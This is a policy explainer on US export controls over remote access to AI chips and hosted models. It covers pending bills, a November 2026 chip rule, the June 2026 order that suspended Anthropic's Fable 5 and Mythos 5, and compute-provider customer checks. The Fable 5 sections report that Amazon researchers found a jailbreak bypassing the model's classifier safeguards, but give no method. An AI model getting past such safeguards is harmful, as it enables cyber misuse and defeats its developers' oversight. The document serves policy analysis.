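The bill covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Existing export rules treat people as knowing something if they are aware that it is highly probable. Negligence is a lower bar, because it requires only that they should have known. As worded, the phrase describes how the foreign customer gains access, but a licensing rule would more likely target the cloud company. If BIS applied the standard to cloud companies, one that never asked who owned a large customer could be in breach even if it suspected nothing.

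The main limit is the last part of the definition, which counts access only if the commerce secretary determines that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie took this to mean that the law might not affect all cloud services. However, the secretary controls this limit, and showing that a use "could" pose a risk does not require much evidence.

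If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write regulations before any rentals were restricted. These would specify which items need a licence for remote access, which customers and uses the requirement covers, and how BIS will judge applications. BIS could limit the rules to large clusters of AI chips, or extend them to chip design software and hosted models. Latham & Watkins note that the 2024 version of the bill mentioned quantum computers, which suggests lawmakers had more than AI in mind.

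### The Senate bill

In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version, S. 3519. It applies to a "foreign person of concern", meaning the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there, and people under those countries' jurisdiction. Hong Kong and Macau are also included. The bill covers only items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods and technology, which excludes most everyday products.

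*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence if it found a risk to national security. The bill names three kinds of dangerous use: surveillance that undermines human rights, access to tools for offensive cyber operations, and the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, automate cyber attacks or evade human oversight.

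The dispute over this version is about which types of cloud service the bill covers. The Senate bill covers only "infrastructure as a service", as defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the customer rents servers, storage and processors and installs its own software. With "platform as a service", the cloud company also runs the operating system and the tools, and the customer brings only its code and data. "Software as a service" gives the customer a finished application, such as webmail or a chatbot.

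IAPS argue that the Senate's definition leaves an obvious way round the law. A Chinese developer that could not rent bare servers could upload its data and training program to a managed service, which would run the job on the same chips. IAPS therefore want the bill to cover platforms, in particular any service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

The criticism is sound, because the two services produce the same trained model. But the proposed fix, a definition broad enough to cover managed training, may also cover some access to hosted models. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock let customers both adapt a model and send it prompts, and a customer who does either could be said to "operate" it.

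The House bill appears to cover foreign access to hosted AI models outright. That would give BIS clear authority to decide which foreigners may use American models, a power it has never clearly had. IAPS warns that a broadly worded bill could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software. But it thinks Congress could use the bill to state what BIS may and may not do, so that officials stop relying on older powers that fit AI models poorly, and it does not conclude that hosted models should be left out.

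### What BIS did without the bill

When introducing the Senate bill, McCormick said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. Eleven months later, BIS restricted much of that access by requiring a licence for the chips instead. Under its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

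"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. BIS has set the limit well below the size of a leading training run. The limit applies to running models as well as training them.

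The rule adds up the compute of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among sites that function as one. It doesn't add up the compute of separate sites, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although slow links between them would make it hard to train one large model.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand stops serving local banks and starts renting the same machines to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

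BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exempts a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips, but the limits of the exception are hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while Amazon installs the same chips nearby without one. The requirement makes chips easier to trace but favours the American companies that already own much of the world's compute.

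In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without overturning it. Using a chip remotely still does not count as an export. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, reexported or transferred abroad, so the rule appears not to stop a data centre in Virginia from renting chips to a company in Beijing. Either version of the bill would let BIS control such rentals.

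| | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may need a licence | Remote access | Remote access | The export or transfer of chips |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of four named countries | Companies from embargoed countries or Macau |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and related products |
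| Services | Any access over a network, apparently including hosted models | Rented servers, storage and processors | Computing power above the limit, provided directly or through others |
| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Status on 9 December 2026 | Passed by the House only | In committee | In force |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would last longer, but both versions of the bill permit controls but don't require them, so a later administration could decline to impose any.

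### Arguments against control

Cloud companies would bear most of the cost. Latham & Watkins advises them to prepare by screening customers, checking the network addresses they connect from, and logging who uses what. It also warns that customers could temporarily lose access while BIS considers an application. Large companies can absorb this work more easily than small ones. The uncertainty may cost more than the paperwork, because data centres depend on multi-year contracts and nobody can yet say what BIS would require under the bill.

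Another objection is that customers would turn to other suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument at a Senate hearing in December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Huang wanted China to have access to earlier generations of chips so that it would remain dependent on American infrastructure. Nvidia has an interest in this view, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for renting, because the owner can cut off a customer who rents a chip but can't control one that has been sold or smuggled into China.

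The weakness of the argument is that customers keep the weights of any model they have trained, so their dependence on rented chips gives the United States influence only over models they have yet to train.

A Chinese customer would also gain little by leaving Amazon for a cloud company in another country. US jurisdiction follows the chips, so a foreign company with Nvidia hardware faces the same restrictions. Only a company with Chinese or other unrestricted chips escapes them. Customers from friendly countries have more reason to leave. Under the House bill, a German carmaker that rents servers from Amazon in Frankfurt is a foreign person with remote access to a US item. BIS may never restrict such a customer, but it could do so with only a finding by the secretary and a new regulation. The Senate bill avoids this problem by naming the countries of concern.

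Cloud companies also have trouble identifying their customers. A Chinese developer can rent through a company in Singapore that has a local address and bank account. Under the November rule, data centres must investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a reseller with no Chinese owners can still pass on the computing time. In the distillation campaigns against Anthropic, resellers quickly replaced accounts that the company had closed. But large training runs are easier to find than prompts spread over thousands of accounts, so the difficulty of verifying customers is a stronger objection to controls on hosted models than to controls on big clusters.

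In June 2026 the House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) that Gottheimer wanted to stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy". Nvidia has announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US audits. Tracking shows whether a chip has gone missing, but not who is using it remotely.

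The most serious objection to the House bill is its breadth. Its sponsors describe a problem with AI chips and a handful of countries, but the text covers every foreigner and nearly every American product usable online. Adding platforms to the Senate bill would achieve the sponsors' aim while giving BIS much less power.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has also taken up remote access in another bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three measures on exports to China to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other measures often try to attach them to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December as the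 *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

According to Techkoll, this text contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act also deals with Chinese firms' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick supports.

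Remote access therefore appears to be in the defence bill as part of the AI Overwatch Act, not as the Remote Access Security Act. Neither account gives the wording, so it is unclear whether the provision creates a general licensing power or only restricts Chinese firms' use of overseas sites. If it only restricts that use, it would largely put the November rule into statute and would not cover data centres in the United States.

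The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with votes in both chambers to follow. Unless H.R. 2683 or S. 3519 becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

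## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer worldwide. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clear power over such access, had been pending in the Senate since January. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court has decided whether it was lawful.

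### Launch and shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked anything that looked like hacking, along with many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and that the government had not objected.

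Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos, which Anthropic had first released in April. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. At the government's request, Anthropic cut off a telecoms company that other reports identified as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so what happened next may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

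Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

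On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

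### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order extended to deemed exports, so it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including many of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries based on their location, but citizenship is much harder to establish.

A multi-tenant service identifies customers by their accounts. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that opening an account takes only an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, and that users can easily disguise their location. Even a passport check would not have been precise enough, because the export rules count an Indian citizen on a temporary visa as a "foreign person" but not an Indian colleague with US permanent residence.

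Business customers made the order harder to comply with, because the host may not know who uses their tools. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might have to control every internal tool and automated agent through which a foreign employee could reach a restricted model, even indirectly. Anthropic would have needed such checks from all its customers on a Friday evening, under threat of prosecution, but instead shut the models down for everyone.

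The R Street Institute's description of compliance as "completely impossible" was true on the night, but in a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick set a rule that a host could follow. Commerce replaced its test of each user's citizenship with a list of customers, which a host can enforce account by account. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were covered, including major companies and government agencies.

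The second letter didn't mention Fable 5. A list works for a product with a hundred customers, but Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, the remaining requirements were to stay in force "until further notice". Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to bring it back on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

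The order worked as a fast and complete recall because users had no copies of the model to return. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could restore the service within a day. But the order also took the model away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available.

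### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In posts quoted by Rozenshtein, he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found the bypass, and that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he declined. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction to the warning.

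Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had also reviewed the report that it believed had led to the order, and said the findings were narrow. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. In later tests, Anthropic found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

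Anthropic has given more specific evidence than the government, which has published none, but most of it comes from Anthropic itself, which ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report. The best outside support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

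The tests show that Amazon's report contained no new hacking ability, but they can't rule out that someone could have taken the method further. This matters more for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.5 because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is stronger. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was worrying even if only harmless answers had come through so far.

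Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards a government might use. It can restrict a model only if the model adds to what adversaries can already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic assumes the first standard in its defence. The argument for the second standard is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Hoefer adds that the second standard is easier to administer, since officials need not know what every other model can do, but that it could cover nearly every leading model.

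The argument about irreversible spread is weaker for a hosted model, because the host can still repair or withdraw it later. But the host can't undo the damage that attackers do in the meantime, or take back training data that competitors extract. The order was therefore easier to justify as a short pause for testing than as a licence requirement with no end date.

The two accounts of Anthropic's refusal are partly compatible, because a fix was possible but not within 90 minutes. Anthropic kept the models running until the letter came, and says it had little time and no details. It then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

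### The "is informed" letter

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence from now on, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. They often precede a public rule and usually concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

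Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Commerce relied on. The first, 15 CFR § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 USC § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

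Mayer Brown accepts that foreign military intelligence might well want a model with these hacking skills, but restricting every foreigner on that ground had no precedent. Commerce could answer that spies don't register under their own names, and that a ban limited to a few countries would push them to use intermediaries in other countries, as happened in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic. But the order did not restrict Americans, who can also pass on the model's answers. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it feared.

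The second provision comes with an interagency and public notice process, set out in section 4817(b)(2). On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The members asked for a reply by 26 June.

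### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. With a hosted model, that something could be the weights, the answers, or access to the running model.

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, but users never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

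A theory based on the model's answers avoids that difficulty, because the answers do reach the user. Export law defines technology to include information "necessary" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool, the text might count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner might be an export. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. A recipe or a letter to a landlord would clearly fall outside that definition, so the theory supports banning certain answers but not the whole model.

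Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter referred to the models, not their answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone build or use. The dangerous answers also did not exist yet, and BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Commerce could try to justify a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question would then depend again on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed.

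The order makes most sense as a control on access itself, but its legal basis is weakest on that reading because such a control contradicts BIS's long-standing view of cloud services. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that users abroad gain access to an ability while the technology stays in the United States. A user of Fable 5 doesn't see the weights or source code and learns little about how Anthropic built the model. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act on the assumption that Commerce needed new powers to control such use.

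Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. If a competitor can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, each answer transfers a little of the technology. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this risk, since it has accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing the model's output to object code, the machine-runnable form that a compiler produces from the source code programmers write. A skilled engineer can reconstruct part of the source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. The export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports, so a company may give a foreigner in the United States a working program without a licence under that rule. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable 5 should not count as a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

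The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. A simpler defence for users abroad is that Anthropic sends them no code from the model. Distillation also takes huge numbers of prompts, so the risk of it could justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts, but not a ban on a Canadian developer who asks ten questions a day.

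The export rules exempt software that a company has already made widely available, and Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption for Fable 5, according to Harvard Law Review. Under the government's theory that giving someone access to a model releases it to them, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the public for three days before the letter arrived. The same reasoning would not protect Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

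Other laws would not have solved the problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, applies more easily to services, and sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. But the Act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could also have put the models on its control list, but the only entry written for AI weights was part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

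Lawyers differed on the strength of the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered remote use. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published code as speech. The doubters have the better case on access, the part of the order that affected customers.

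### The customer that sued

A court came close to examining these arguments when Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers who worked from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion asked the court to annul the order and, The Next Web (2026) reported, planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

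Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on the government's theory, and Commerce could use it again. A future claimant would face the same timing problem. Customers lost the model in an evening and got it back in less than three weeks, before most lawsuits would reach a decision.

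### Amazon's several roles

Amazon, the reported source of the warning, was also an investor in Anthropic, rented computing power to it, resold its models and belonged to Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan put Amazon's investment since 2023 at no less than $13 billion. Fortune (2026) put it at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. It also attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic.

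With that much at stake, Amazon had little financial reason to want the models shut down. Jassy also raised concerns with Bessent about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's, and may not have expected an order against Anthropic alone. Amazon refused to discuss the conversations, saying only that governments often ask large cloud companies for advice on security risks.

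Concentration by company helped the warning reach the government. Amazon had early access, skilled testers and a chief executive who could speak to the treasury secretary the same day. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have sent it to Anthropic and waited. But Commerce restricted a product within about a day of hearing from a company with several interests in the matter. Commerce has not published its own assessment. CAISI could have checked the claim, since it already tests leading models before release.

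Concentration also made the order easy to carry out. Amazon could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock, but not from Anthropic's own service or from Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Commerce removed it from all of them with one letter to the developer. A government that wants to stop a hosted model can do so most effectively through the developer, even when other companies run the machines.

### What Anthropic agreed to

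The withdrawal letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the company agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

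In its own, more detailed account, Anthropic says it will give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Neither account includes a test that a model must pass or a deadline for the government's decision.

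Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The scale thus reflects Anthropic's position in the argument about which risks count, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are helping to draft it, sell access to the models it would apply to.

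The closest thing to a standing procedure is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The R Street Institute notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing of such models, which is what the letter to Anthropic imposed.

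In practice, the voluntary process became harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Someone familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the letter amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to receive the next one. When Lutnick announced the return of the Claude models, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

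Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and the government were also working on a policy for similar cases. Mayer Brown suggested a more conventional route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, so that developers could see in advance which models needed a licence. BIS's November rule on remote access concerns chips and servers rather than models. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set out the process in law. For now, developers have to ask the administration whether their next model will need a licence.

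## Customer checks by cloud companies that rent out AI chips

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic was already selling it. A developer that is still training a model may have no users or publicity, but unless it owns a data centre, it has to rent thousands of chips from a compute provider, which knows how many it rents. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these providers identify their largest customers, as banks must. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into a wider set of duties that ordinary web hosts do not have. The Commerce Department proposed its own version that year but has not put it into force.

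### Know-your-customer rules

US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity. In 2023, no US law required cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted to require such checks without banning all Chinese customers, because a provider can always cut off access to a rented chip. They would have barred large rentals only to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, unless the department granted a licence.

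The checks would start once a customer's chips had performed a certain total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the number used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had reached that level.

The provider would record the customer's registration, directors and tax number. It would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document of everyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it. It would check these details against government registers, then ask what the compute was for. It would tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those with unexplained funding or asking for far more compute than leading models needed.

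A provider cannot always tell in advance who will cross the threshold, because the total grows as the customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim therefore propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the checks were still incomplete at 100 per cent, the provider would end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, since rentals of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate them with sales staff. Most customers also use either far less than the threshold or far more.

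Banking history suggests that such duties need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file many more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, though a scheme limited to the largest users of AI chips would cost much less.

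### Securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers. One is securing, which means protecting models and data from theft. The provider guards the building, updates the software built into its hardware, keeps customers' work separate and runs firewalls. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures, combined with good practice by the customer, stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a well-resourced state hacking group. They want stricter standards for sites that can train the most advanced models.

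As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who rented which chips and for how long. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use these records to trace its developer. Governments could also receive anonymised totals to see how demand for compute is changing. The provider would not have to analyse the records or look for wrongdoing.

Verifying a customer's declared use takes more effort. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips and declares that it will use them to run an existing chatbot. The provider would compare the chips' activity with the declaration, and ask questions if the activity looked more like training. If the law required developers to notify the government of large training runs, the provider could ask for proof of notification before providing the chips. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky work.

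The provider could enforce a rule by refusing a rental, reducing the number of chips while it investigated, or closing the account. Its contracts already allow this. But in 2024, Heim and colleagues found no US authority that explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. They want formal rules on when providers must act, and a process for appeals. Appeals matter because a wrongly suspended developer could lose weeks of work, and some providers compete with the developers they might suspend.

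### What a provider can learn without reading the data

The provider does not need to see a customer's code or training data for most of this work.

| Information | What it shows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Names, owners, payment details and network addresses | Who is renting | False papers or a front company can hide the real customer |
| Type of chip, number of chips and hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Does not show the purpose |
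| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job, and whether it resembles training | The customer can disguise the pattern, usually at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips and their memory | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Not every provider collects it |
| Code, training data and weights | What the model is and how the developer made it | The provider normally cannot inspect them |

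Training and inference differ in their network traffic and computing load. The machines in a large training run mostly exchange data with one another, in regular patterns. When a company runs a finished model for the public, prompts come in from outside, answers go back, and the load changes with the number of users. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six providers indicated that companies like theirs often already collect data about this activity to improve their services.

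To turn these differences into a test, a provider would run known jobs on each type of cluster it offers and record the patterns. It could then compare customers' jobs with these records and with what the customers declared, and investigate unclear cases by hand. It would have to update the test regularly, because new chips and training methods change the patterns.

### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used. The basic formula is:

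operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, about that of an H100, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A cluster of 100,000 such chips needs about 29 days.

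The size of the cluster therefore determines how long a provider has to act. If Egan and Heim's threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the warning at 80 per cent would leave 58 days to complete the checks on the smaller cluster, but less than six on the larger one. For the largest customers, the provider would need to finish them before the rental began.

The provider has all these figures except the utilisation, which it may have to estimate. If it assumes 100 per cent, it gets an upper limit on the computation, and the 10,000 chips could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days instead of 289. It can narrow the range using memory traffic, power draw and counters built into the chips.

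A legal threshold would need fixed rules for these estimates. Heim and colleagues, for example, estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But if each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that cluster, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. A difference of that size could decide whether a provider had to report a customer.

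The total also covers all of the customer's computing, not just the training of one model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as its final training run, because developers test and refine versions along the way. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that amount. The provider can use the total to decide when to ask questions, but not as proof that the customer has trained a model above the threshold.

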